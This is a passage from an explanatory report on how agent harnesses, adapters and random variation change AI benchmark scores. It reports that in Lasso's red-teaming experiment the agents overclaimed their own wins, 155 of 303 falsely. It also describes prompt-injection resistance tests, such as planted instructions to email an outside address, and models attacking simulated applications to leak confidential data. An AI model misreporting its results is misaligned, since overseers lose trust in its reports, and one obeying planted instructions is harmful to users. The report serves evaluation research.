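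The model accounts for about 23% of the total of 120.7, the harness for 2% and the interaction for 76%. The same calculation on all 42 cells gives about 27% for the model, 54% for the harness and 19% for the interaction. Both sets of shares are calculated from the published defence rates, with every pairing weighted equally, and do not appear in the paper.

The four cells exaggerate the interaction because they were chosen for crossing over. Agent-E and Skyvern 1.0 have the two highest average scores of any harness, 79.7% and 78.4%, so comparing them shows almost no harness effect. Three of the four cells are also among the four in the table that lie furthest from what the averages predict. By contrast, with GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet under SeeAct and Agent-E, the harness accounts for about 96% of the variance and the interaction for less than 1%. The full table is a better guide, because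 a few striking cells can be picked to support almost any view of the harness.

Even at 19%, the interaction is large enough to change a ranking. The averages of any two of the seven models across harnesses typically differ by about 9 points, and in any one harness the interaction typically shifts that gap by about 8 points (root mean squares over all pairs, again by arithmetic). Model A's six-point lead in the hypothetical leaderboard is smaller than that shift.

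Of the 21 possible pairs of models, 15 change order in at least one harness. Some of these changes mean little because the gaps are tiny. Opus beats GPT-5.1 by 0.01 points under the text version of Browser Use, while defence rates had an average standard deviation of 1.73 points when the researchers repeated the benchmark three times with two of the models. Eight of the 15 pairs change order only under Agent-E, and Opus ranks first or second under every other harness. The ranking is therefore partly consistent across harnesses, but one very different harness is enough to change much of it.

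### How a harness can do the model's defending

The seven models' scores lie within nine points of each other under Agent-E, compared with 35 points under Skyvern 2.0. This is probably because Agent-E stops many attacks before the model has to judge the risky action. It first interprets the user's request and can end the task then. It also extracts the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task, so hidden instructions often don't reach the planner.

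To test these explanations, the researchers changed individual parts of the harnesses, always using GPT-4o and samples of 100 attacks. They measured how many of the attacks that reached a given stage were stopped there.

- Replacing Agent-E's prompt for interpreting requests with the less detailed one from Skyvern 2.0 lowered the share stopped at that stage from 75.6% to 53.9%.
- Removing warnings such as "Don't login into a page if you don't have to" from the planning prompt of Browser Use (vision) lowered it from 73.9% to 43.5%.
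- Showing Agent-E's planner the user's original request raised it from 19.4% to 43.6%.
- Letting Agent-E's model see every element of the page lowered it from 56.9% to 50.7%, a much smaller change.

Most of these changes are a few lines of text. The figures are for single stages, not the overall defence rate, since a later stage may catch what an earlier one misses. Other contrasts in the paper, such as text versus screenshots, rest only on comparisons of whole harnesses that differ in several ways. The reviewers of *Harness Matters* made the same distinction.

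Excluding capability failures also means that the defence rates do not all cover the same attacks. Agents completed enough to be scored on 61% of the tasks under Agent-E and on 85% under Skyvern 2.0. If the tasks Agent-E cannot handle are also harder to defend, its rates are too high. The researchers repeated the regression with the excluded cases relabelled in extreme ways, and all three effects remained significant. This supports the existence of the interaction, but not the exact figures or the exact order within a harness.

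### Studies that find small differences between harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ask whether swapping the harness changes a score by more than repeating the run does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line. They divided the main tasks, which came from SWE-bench Verified, into the 45 hardest and a pool of 447 others. For every model, they repeated the run in at least one harness with nothing changed.

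No harness led consistently. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses scored best with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for best with the seventh. Their average scores across models were within 1.5 points of each other. On the larger pool, which was run with four models, Liu and Han could bound eight of the 12 differences between harnesses at five points or less.

The pattern was the same for individual tasks. On the hard set, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome when the run was repeated, 13% when the harness changed, and 26% when the model changed. The agent edited much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun. Costs differed far more between harnesses. One model cost three to four times as much per attempt in its most expensive harness as in its cheapest.

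There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger pool, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Liu and Han trace this mainly to replies cut off at the length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after a cutoff, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146, which fits the explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, and it led in both runs. On the larger pool, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with that model.

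*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a similar result from two models, three harnesses and 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses and by 4 to 10 points between models. The 95% interval for the largest harness difference just touches zero, and the intervals for the other harness differences include it. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The evidence on success rates is thin because each pairing of model and harness had only one attempt per task. One table also gives the weakest pairing a success rate of 38%, while the count of solved tasks in another implies 34%.

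Outside coding, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the harnesses changed the average score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because the splitting dropped the answer options.

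These averages hide the clearest interaction in any of the studies. On the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better when the third harness replaced direct questioning. The 0.5% also isn't comparable to the 54% from WebTrap Farm. The 0.5% is a share of the variance in outcomes across different benchmarks, and neither harness nor benchmark explains most of that variance, whereas the 54% is a share of the variance between 42 averages on one benchmark. Gringras used short question-answering tasks, which the Binding Constraint Thesis doesn't cover.

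### A smaller case from banking

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether agents in a simulated bank followed its rules, for example by refusing to cancel a loan after the 14-day limit. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses, and a case counted as correct only if the agent broke no rules and refused nothing that was permitted. One harness gathered the relevant facts in advance. The other four let the model call tools step by step. Of these, one had no additions, one made the rules available only through a search function, one put a long customer history in the prompt, and one had a second copy of the model review each action.

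Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. But Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with the reviewer (93.6%) and last with the search function (82.1%). For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the best and worst harnesses were 1.9 points apart, which is not a detectable difference.

The evidence that the ranking truly changes is weak. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and the test for interaction gave p = 0.07, which is not significant at the usual threshold. Huyut therefore treats the changes in rank as a warning about tests with a single harness and does not claim a precise order. The drop for Qwen3.8-flash-next is better supported, because it did significantly worse with the search function than with two of the other harnesses, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

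### Reconciling the findings

The same decomposition works for every study that publishes a complete table of models and harnesses. The shares below are calculated from the published scores, averaged over repeated runs where there were any. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The last column includes chance, which could account for much of that share in the smaller studies.

| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
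|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 3 models, 3 harnesses | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| *Harness Matters*, 7 models, 6 harnesses | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Huyut, 4 models, 5 harnesses | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Vats and Golev, 2 models, 3 harnesses | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks, 7 models, 3 harnesses | 96% | 0% | 4% |

One reason for the spread is the choice of models. In Liu and Han's study, average success on the hard tasks runs from 26% for the weakest model to 82% for the strongest, so the model's share is bound to be large. Without those two, the remaining five models score between 39% and 53%, and the shares are about 67% for the model, 4% for the harness and 29% for interaction and chance. This still counts against the Binding Constraint Thesis if models within a 13-point range are "comparable", which the thesis's definition leaves open. Liu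 and Han also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which five harnesses spanned 4.9 points with one model and 12 models spanned 16.8 points in one harness. Whether those 12 models are comparable is also open.

The choice of harnesses also matters. The position paper compared a deliberately poor harness with better ones, while Vats and Golev gave their three harnesses largely identical system prompts. But even harnesses with very different prompts can perform similarly. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, yet their average success rates hardly differed. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) provides 12 dimensions for describing how coding harnesses differ, but there is no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are overall. Without one, the harness's share of a score depends on which harnesses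 a researcher included.

The type of task probably matters too. In coding, the model and every part of the harness serve the same goal, which a capable model can reach with different tools. In a test of resistance, the harness may contain a defence of its own, as Agent-E does, or may push the agent to finish the task regardless. That would explain why the web agents differ so much more than the coding agents. This is plausible but untested, since no study has run the same models and harnesses on both kinds of task. Huyut also cites a counterexample, a study that found nearly identical rates of harmful violations by coding agents in three harnesses. Some of the reported gaps may also come from faults in translating between model and harness rather than from the design of either.

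The studies agree more about individual pairings of model and harness than about average effects. Liu and Han found no harness that was best overall, but OpenCode was the worst choice for one model and the best for another. Gringras found a small average effect, but two models' scores moved in opposite directions by more than 15 points each. A harness can therefore make almost no difference on average and still determine which of two models scores higher. Claude Opus 4.5's first place under Skyvern 1.0 is a poor guide for a buyer who intends to run the model in Agent-E.

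## Adapters: when the connection to the model changes the result

Some score differences between harnesses come from the adapter rather than the harness's design. The adapter should only translate messages between the harness and the model, so that the model receives the same information and the harness carries out the same actions as they would without translation. A faulty adapter loses or changes part of a message, and readers of the score blame the model for the error.

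The boundary isn't always sharp. For instance, a rule that shortens long outputs could be part of either piece of software. For a comparison, it matters whether the software changes only the form of a message or also the information the model receives and the number of attempts it gets.

### One tool call, step by step

A resistance test might give an agent access to email, plant an instruction to write to an outside address, and then use a program to check whether a message was sent. If the model tries to comply, its tool call must still pass through several steps, and a fault at any of them can distort the result.

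The adapter first gives the model a schema, a structured description of the tool's name, purpose and inputs. If the provider rejects the schema, or the adapter drops a required input such as the recipient, the model can't make a valid call. No email goes out, and the checker counts the attack as a failure. A valid schema can also suit one model badly. *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate tools for viewing and editing. It also had trouble telling line numbers from the text of a file, although line numbers helped most other models. In a test of attacking skill, either problem would look like a lack of ability.

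Next, the adapter packs the prompt, the conversation and the schemas into a request in the provider's format. A safety filter may inspect this request before the model receives it, and a blocked request looks like a refusal by the model. *Pentest Tests*, a set of trials in which models try to break into test systems, distinguishes blocks from refusals by the reason the provider gives for why a reply ended. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 in all six scenarios before it ran any commands. Claude Fable 5 ran no commands either, but its replies of two to six tokens ended with the normal stop signal, so *Pentest Tests* classifies them as deliberate refusals. The signal is good evidence of a refusal but not proof, because a model that receives a garbled request may also end its reply normally after a few words.

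The adapter then has to find the tool call in the model's reply. In the bug report *Kimi K2.5 interleaved tool calls not supported*, vikanezrimaya, a user of the search company Kagi's AI assistant, described a fault at this step. Kimi K2.5 made a tool call, wrote a sentence and tried a second call, which the software couldn't handle. This is only one user's report, and a later reply assumes that updates have fixed the problem. But the same fault would be hard to spot in the email test. If the agent read a message with its first call and tried to send the email with its second, but the software carried out only the first, the agent would appear to have read the planted instruction and ignored it.

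When a call is malformed or the provider's server fails, the software can report the error to the model, repeat the request or end the run. Ending the run makes a temporary fault look like an inability or a refusal, as happened with Claude in the first draft of the study of 400 simulated break-ins. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command-line agents, separately records provider failures and the tasks they affected, but Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the score, whatever its cause. Their rule stops evaluators from inflating a score by discarding inconvenient runs, but it also lowers a model's score when its provider has an outage.

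Finally, the result has to get back to the model. Gupta and colleagues use the term "intent-execution gap" both for cases where the software does something other than what the model intended and for cases where it gives the model a false picture of what happened. For example, the software may silently replace every occurrence of a function call when the model intended to replace only one, or it may shorten an output and leave out the failed test that the model needed to see. In the email test, a lost confirmation could lead the model to report that it couldn't send a message that had gone out. A judge that reads only the model's final reply would then record a successful attack as a failed one.

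Most of these faults, like a blocked run, lower a model's score for attacking skill and improve its score for resistance. The paired harmless tasks in *Harness Matters* would reveal an email tool that never works, but not a filter that blocks only requests that look harmful.

### A thousand attacks through two harnesses

Lasso Security sells automated attack testing for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that testing a model alone is not enough. Its 2026 experiment is still an unusually clear example of the connection to the model changing the result. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* describes the experiment and includes an interview with Lasso engineer Michael Sromin.

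The tested models, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, acted as attackers. Each tried to make simulated applications break their own rules, for example by disclosing confidential information. The 20 missions covered finance, law, health care, customer support and education. Each model attempted every mission five times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 1,000 runs, or 100 per pairing of model and harness. The researchers kept the attacker's instructions and the targets the same, and told the attacker to work through a single tool that sent messages to the target.

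One harness was deepagents, an open-source product from LangChain that works with models from many providers. The other was Claude Agent SDK, which Anthropic, Claude's developer, built around its own message format. The four other models therefore needed a translation layer to run in it. All requests passed through the same gateway, LiteLLM, to models hosted on Microsoft Azure, so that the same provider filters applied to every model.

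Averaged over all five models, the two harnesses had almost the same success rate. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also scored nearly the same in both. Kimi K2.6, however, averaged 14.3 turns per attack and won 22 times in deepagents, but averaged 1.0 turn and won once in Claude Agent SDK. Sromin blames the translation, which Underhill reports interrupted tool calls and ended many attacks early. Kimi's 22 wins in deepagents show that it was willing and able to attack, which someone who saw only the Claude Agent SDK result would doubt.

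The translation layer did not break DeepSeek, which also needed it. DeepSeek used its full budget of 20 turns in both harnesses and had similar overall success, although which harness gave better results depended on the kind of mission. TechTalks attributes that difference to where each harness places the attacker's instructions in the prompt. Placement is part of harness design, but the experiment did not test it on its own. Kimi's collapse, by contrast, is specific to one combination of model and translation layer, so better software could remove it.

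The provider's filter produced a second anomaly. It stopped about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks in deepagents, all on the same four missions, but none on those missions in Claude Agent SDK. Each mission was run five times, so the filter apparently stopped nearly all 20 deepagents runs. Sromin concludes that a filter's effect depends on the format of a request as well as its content.

However, the requests also differed in content. Deepagents adds 7,041 characters after the attacker's instructions. Claude Agent SDK puts a line of 148 characters before them and another 28,595 characters in its tool schemas. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of this extra text, but GPT-5.4 itself didn't refuse anything in either case. The blocks hurt deepagents' results and the translation fault hurt Claude Agent SDK's, which may partly explain why the two averages were so close.

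The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. They claimed 303 wins, 155 of them falsely, and failed to notice 30 real ones. With both harnesses, they claimed between 1.5 and almost 2 times as many wins as they actually had. Sromin recommends using a separate judge that does not know which harness it is judging and, where possible, planting a secret in the target so that a program can check for an exact match.

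The counts and percentages do not seem to be based on the same number of runs. Sromin says that the agents' own reports would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. The counts imply 178 wins, of which the agents correctly claimed 148 and missed 30. Out of 1,000 runs, those 178 wins would be 17.8%, and the 303 claimed wins would be 30.3%. Both of Sromin's percentages fit a total of about 720 runs instead. Similarly, Kimi's 22 wins would be 22% of 100 runs, but Underhill gives roughly 24%, which fits about 92 runs.

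Neither account explains which runs are missing. A faulty connection produces crashed and blocked runs, and an evaluator might well exclude them, so the raw counts are safer to use than the percentages. But Kimi's wins fell from 22 to one, so no plausible choice of denominator would change the conclusion about it.

### Lessons from porting benchmarks

Adapters can also be on the benchmark's side. Connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents one pair at a time takes 1,760 connections. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 102 by translating each benchmark once into a common format, which consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution, and connecting each agent once to that format. However, a fault in a benchmark's adapter then affects every agent tested on that benchmark.

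To check a port, the researchers run the same agent and model several times on the original benchmark and on the ported version, then compare the average scores. An automated reviewer, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also inspect each adapter. Faults still got through these checks. The adapter for GAIA2, a benchmark that simulates events while the agent works, never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for. As a result, every run on all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review timed out, whatever the agent did. In a table of scores, these tasks would look too hard for any model.

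Those tasks reached review because they looked hard. To get a small set of difficult problems, the researchers kept only the 1,311 of 6,627 tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts. Such a filter keeps every task that no agent can pass. Human reviewers then examined the hardest candidates left after an automated check and rejected about a third as broken.

Some of the faults were in the benchmarks' tests rather than in adapters. The tests for one task in SWE-bench Pro checked for labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned. In CRustBench, where agents translate programs from one language into another, the tests rejected correct translations whose interfaces differed from the reference version's.

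A task that no model can pass lowers every model's score but does not change their order. The CRustBench fault can change the order, because a model loses points only when its correct answer differs from the reference, and some models may give such answers more often than others.

### One harness with small adjustments for each model

A good connection should recover abilities that a bad one can hide. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested this with their own harness, Simple Strands Agent. They ran 38 models from seven families on four benchmarks of programming and command-line work, although not every model took all four. Each model attempted each of its benchmarks five times. The execution loop, the feedback to the model and the scoring were the same for all models, and only narrow adapters varied. GPT models, for example, perform better when they edit code with a command that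 takes changes in a particular format.

Even the prompt had to differ between models, because the same wording would have put some of them at a disadvantage. Claude models worked better with a numerical target such as "make 50+ tool calls", which pushed them to check their assumptions instead of reasoning at length. Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok often made empty tool calls until they reached the number. They worked better with a general instruction to use tools as much as possible.

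Providers had published scores for 66 of the model-benchmark pairs. The shared harness matched or beat 61 of these scores, with 44 inside its 95% confidence interval and 17 below it. Four of the five scores above the interval were on SWE-bench Pro. The public version of that benchmark accidentally includes the later history of the code, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that this leak raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. The leak may also have raised some of the published scores.

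This is good evidence that most of these scores do not depend on the provider's own harness, at least in programming. It is weaker evidence about the adapters, because the count of 61 compares the harness with published scores, not with the same harness without the adapters. Matching a published score is also easier where the confidence interval is wide. For a score near 70%, the standard formula gives an interval of about four points on either side with the 445 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2, and less than two with the 2,500 on SWE-bench Verified.

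Gupta and colleagues warn that their results describe configurations and do not establish a general ranking of the providers' models. They add that a badly matched harness can give a stronger and a weaker model nearly the same score.

### A handicap removed or an advantage granted

When evaluators adjust the setup for each model, it is hard to decide how much help is too much. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a benchmark in a provider-neutral harness, but 90% on the same benchmark in a harness that uses context-management features designed by the model's own provider.

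One reading is that the second harness removes a handicap. Context management selects or condenses what the model has already seen, but the model still has to solve the task. If the provider developed the model to work with these features, the neutral harness takes away support the model normally has, much as the translation layer left Kimi without a working tool call. In that case, an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do at its best would be wrong to ignore the 90% result. Security evaluators often want to know this, because a capable attacker will use whatever support makes the model most effective.

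The other reading is that the second harness gives the model an advantage. Choosing what to keep from a long history is part of an agent's work, so features that do it well for the model do more than translate. Another model might gain just as much from features designed by its own provider. Setting the first model's 90% beside the other model's score in the neutral harness would compare a model with tailored support to one without it.

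Two scores for one model are not enough to tell whether a neutral harness distorts the ranking. That would require testing several models, each with and without its own provider's support. If all of them gained a similar amount, the neutral harness would understate every model's performance but could still rank them correctly. If only one model gained, the results would not show whether its provider's support was better than the competitors' or the neutral harness suited that model unusually badly.

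Shi, Lin and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on 54 benchmarks. They tested each of eight models both in its provider's own harness and in Terminus-2, which they used for all providers. The range of the model effects was 5.2 times the range of the harness effects (0.451 against 0.087), so tailored support usually mattered much less than the choice of model. But the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and such a wide spread makes the harness effect look small by comparison, as it did in Liu and Han's study.

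### When identical is not fair

Lasso's runs in Claude Agent SDK used a nearly identical protocol for all five models, but the comparison was not fair. The models had the same instructions, tools, targets and gateway, but the interface was built for Claude. The other four models reached it through a translation, which reduced Kimi's wins from 22 to 1.

A neutral third-party interface still favors models whose training included formats similar to its own. Separate adapters can offset this advantage if they change only the form of the messages and give every model the same information, permitted actions and budget.

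But whoever writes those adapters may know one model better than another. An evaluator who tries ten tool layouts for one model and only one for its competitor has given the first model more help, even if each layout is harmless in itself. Sromin proposes measuring the loss from translation separately, so that readers can see how much of a low score comes from the connection.

The right result to use depends on the reader's question. A company that plans to run Kimi in Claude Agent SDK through the same translation layer should expect about one win in 100 attacks. Someone who wants to know how dangerous Kimi could be in an attacker's hands should start from the result of 22.

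## Random variation: why one run cannot order two models

When an evaluator repeats a test with the same model, settings, harness and adapter, the score usually changes a little. The larger that change is, the less a gap of a few points between two models can mean.

### Sampling and live environments

A language model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then draws the next token at random, with a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the second at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

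The agent's surroundings also vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists the execution and timing of tool calls as possible sources of randomness. For example, a slow server can push a run past its time limit. Security agents may also consult outside sources whose contents change, such as vulnerability databases. Abdelnabi and colleagues see testing against live systems as one way to keep a benchmark current, but they acknowledge that it gives up the controlled conditions that make results comparable between agents and over time.

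### Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to make a test repeatable. This removes the random draw but not small differences in the arithmetic that produces the token scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

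The order of the additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in batches and choose a calculation method to suit the batch size. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the result can be exactly repeatable for a given batch and still differ when the same request is processed in a different batch. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says that hosted models' outputs vary mainly because batch size changes with the load on the server.

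*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measured how often batching changes an answer at temperature 0. Rerunning 60 prompts unchanged gave identical output every time. When the software processed prompts in batches of four, the output changed for 104 of 150 prompts (69.3%) within 128 tokens. Longer answers have more chances to diverge. Under another way of computing the same answers, 32% had diverged after 64 tokens and 60% after 128. An agent's run can be many times longer.

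Batching does not always change a model's answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a small Qwen model, both by itself and in four kinds of batch. Only a batch of eight changed the answer, starting at the 58th token. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested conditions closer to normal use. Repeated requests at temperature 0 always produced the same answer when the server had no other traffic, but with other traffic, four of 12 test cases produced more than one answer in 20 tries.

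*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers can change even when the server handles requests one at a time rather than in batches, because it may reuse stored calculations for text it has already processed. Engineers can remove the effect of batching by using calculations that give the same result in every batch, but *LLM-42* (2026) argues that this slows down every request. An evaluator who reaches a model through a provider's API usually cannot control how the server runs these calculations.

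### From one token to a different outcome

A single changed token matters more to an agent than to a chatbot, because everything the agent does afterwards builds on it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0 on the same task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote that it would "search" for the class in the first run and "check" the source code in the second. In the first run, it looked in one file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

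Two runs of the same model usually diverge early. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at a temperature of 1 and at token 56 at a temperature of 0, so temperature 0 delays the split but doesn't prevent it. The runs can drift further apart on longer tasks. On one long task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

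### How far total scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and it was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature.

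In one harness, temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore test a much weaker agent and still not get them. These models are far from the frontier, and stronger ones may vary less between runs. In Liu and Han's study, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs in the same harness.

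A study of short tasks found much smaller variation. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three hosted models on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, running each task ten times at temperature 0. Each task gives the model a request and some tool descriptions, and a program checks whether the model's tool calls have the right names and inputs.

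| Model | Tasks whose result ever changed | Standard deviation of the difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (0.7%) | 0.28 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 (2.0%) | 0.91 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 (2.7%) | 1.1 points |

They then reworded the requests in four ways that kept the meaning, for example by adding a general instruction to use tools when needed, and ran each version five times. Average accuracy barely changed, and for Llama 3.3 70B it stayed at 82% throughout. But the rewording changed which tasks the models got right, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the test.

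Those ratios are too high because they compare two different scales. The rerun figures describe changes in the total score over 150 tasks, while the rewording figures describe changes in single results, which vary far more because each is either right or wrong. For one pair of wordings, the reported standard deviation of 5.2 points corresponds to two changed results out of 750. The paper's appendix also gives rerun figures for single results. On that scale, rewording caused about 4.5 times as much variation as rerunning for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7 times as much for Gemini, and about the same amount for Llama 3.3 70B.

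The low rerun figures are sound. Chen and colleagues recommend using a budget for more tasks and wordings instead of more reruns, which makes sense for tests like theirs. They caution against extending the result to agents that work through many steps, where an early difference can grow over later steps.

### What more runs can and cannot reduce

Rerunning a test shows only one kind of chance. Another lies in the choice of tasks, since a different set of the same kind would have given a different score. Suppose a model has its own probability *p* of success on each task. These probabilities differ from task to task, and their variance is the between-task variance. On any one task, the result also varies from run to run with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance. If an evaluator draws *n* tasks at random from a larger pool and runs each one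 *k* times, the variance of the average score is

variance of the mean = (between-task variance + within-task variance / *k*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the within-task part. More tasks reduce both.

Devstral-2, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. This implies a within-task variance of about 0.06 and a between-task variance of about 0.17. The standard error (the square root of the variance of the mean) is then 2.2 points with one run and 1.9 with ten. It would still be about 1.85 with unlimited runs.

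Variation between tasks can be ignored if the question is only how a model does on these exact tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs an evaluator needs to answer that narrower question. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their study, detecting a real difference of two points with 80% probability takes about nine runs per agent. Detecting a difference of one point takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent on 500 tasks. But a buyer will use the model on other tasks, so variation between tasks still matters.

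### 24% against 30% on 100 tasks

The hypothetical leaderboard had Model A at 24% and Model B at 30%. Suppose these figures come from one run on 100 attack tasks. With a single run, the between-task and within-task variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the overall rate. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.063

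or 6.3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 12 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an 18-point advantage for A to a 6-point advantage for B. With the same two rates, the evaluator would need about 420 tasks to bring the margin down to six points.

This calculation ignores that both models faced the same 100 tasks. An attack that works against almost any model adds to both rates and cancels out in the gap. Pairing the results by task takes advantage of this, because only the tasks on which the models differ then affect the comparison. If *b* attacks succeed only against B and *c* only against A, the standard error of the gap is

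√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The usual check for paired results is McNemar's test. It gives the probability that fair coin flips would divide the tasks solved by only one model at least as unevenly as the two models did. The rows below show three ways A could score 24% and B 30%.

| Succeeded against both | Only against A | Only against B | 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
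| 24 | 0 | 6 | 4.7 points | 0.03 |
| 22 | 2 | 8 | 6.1 points | 0.11 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 10.7 points | 0.36 |

If every attack that works on A also works on B, a six-point gap on 100 tasks is fairly good evidence that A is more resistant on tasks of this kind. If the two models mostly fall for different attacks, comparing them task by task hardly helps. A leaderboard that prints only the totals doesn't show which case applies, so readers need the result of each task.

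Pairing can't make a very small test sensitive enough. Liu and Han used pairing to compare harnesses, but the same arithmetic applies to models. Rerunning their 45 hard tasks with nothing changed altered about six results. At that rate of disagreement, 45 tasks are too few to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference, however large. With 445 tasks, they could detect a gap of about five percentage points with that probability.

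One of their results also shows why a significant p-value from a single run is worth rechecking. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

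### Why the average can be the wrong security measure

Even an exact average can omit information a defender needs, as the earlier pair of models with the same 5% score showed. In that pair, model C has a 5% chance of failing each of 100 attack tasks on every run, while model D always fails the same five. The standard error on a single run is 2.2 points for both.

All of C's variance is within tasks, so 50 runs per task reduce its standard error to 0.3 points. All of D's variance is between tasks, so its standard error is still 2.2 points after 50 runs. A second run would be enough to suggest whether a model resembles C or D, because D would fail the same five tasks again, while C would fail about five tasks, almost all of them different from the ones it failed the first time.

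Two measures capture this difference. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averages over the tasks. If an agent has made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*. With three successes in four attempts, for instance, there are six ways to choose two attempts. All six include a success, so pass@2 is 1. Three of them consist only of successes, so pass^2 is 0.5.

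On a resistance benchmark, pass@*k* is the share of goals an attacker achieves within *k* tries, and 1 minus pass@*k* is the share on which the defender resists every try. With 50 independent tries, pass@*k* is about 92% against C (1 − 0.95^50) but still only 5% against D.

Real agents solve some tasks more reliably than others, but they don't solve the same set every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in one harness. If it always solved the same tasks, the share solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) would also be 34.4%. If every task were equally hard for it, pass@5 would be about 88%. It actually solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% in all five attempts (pass^5).

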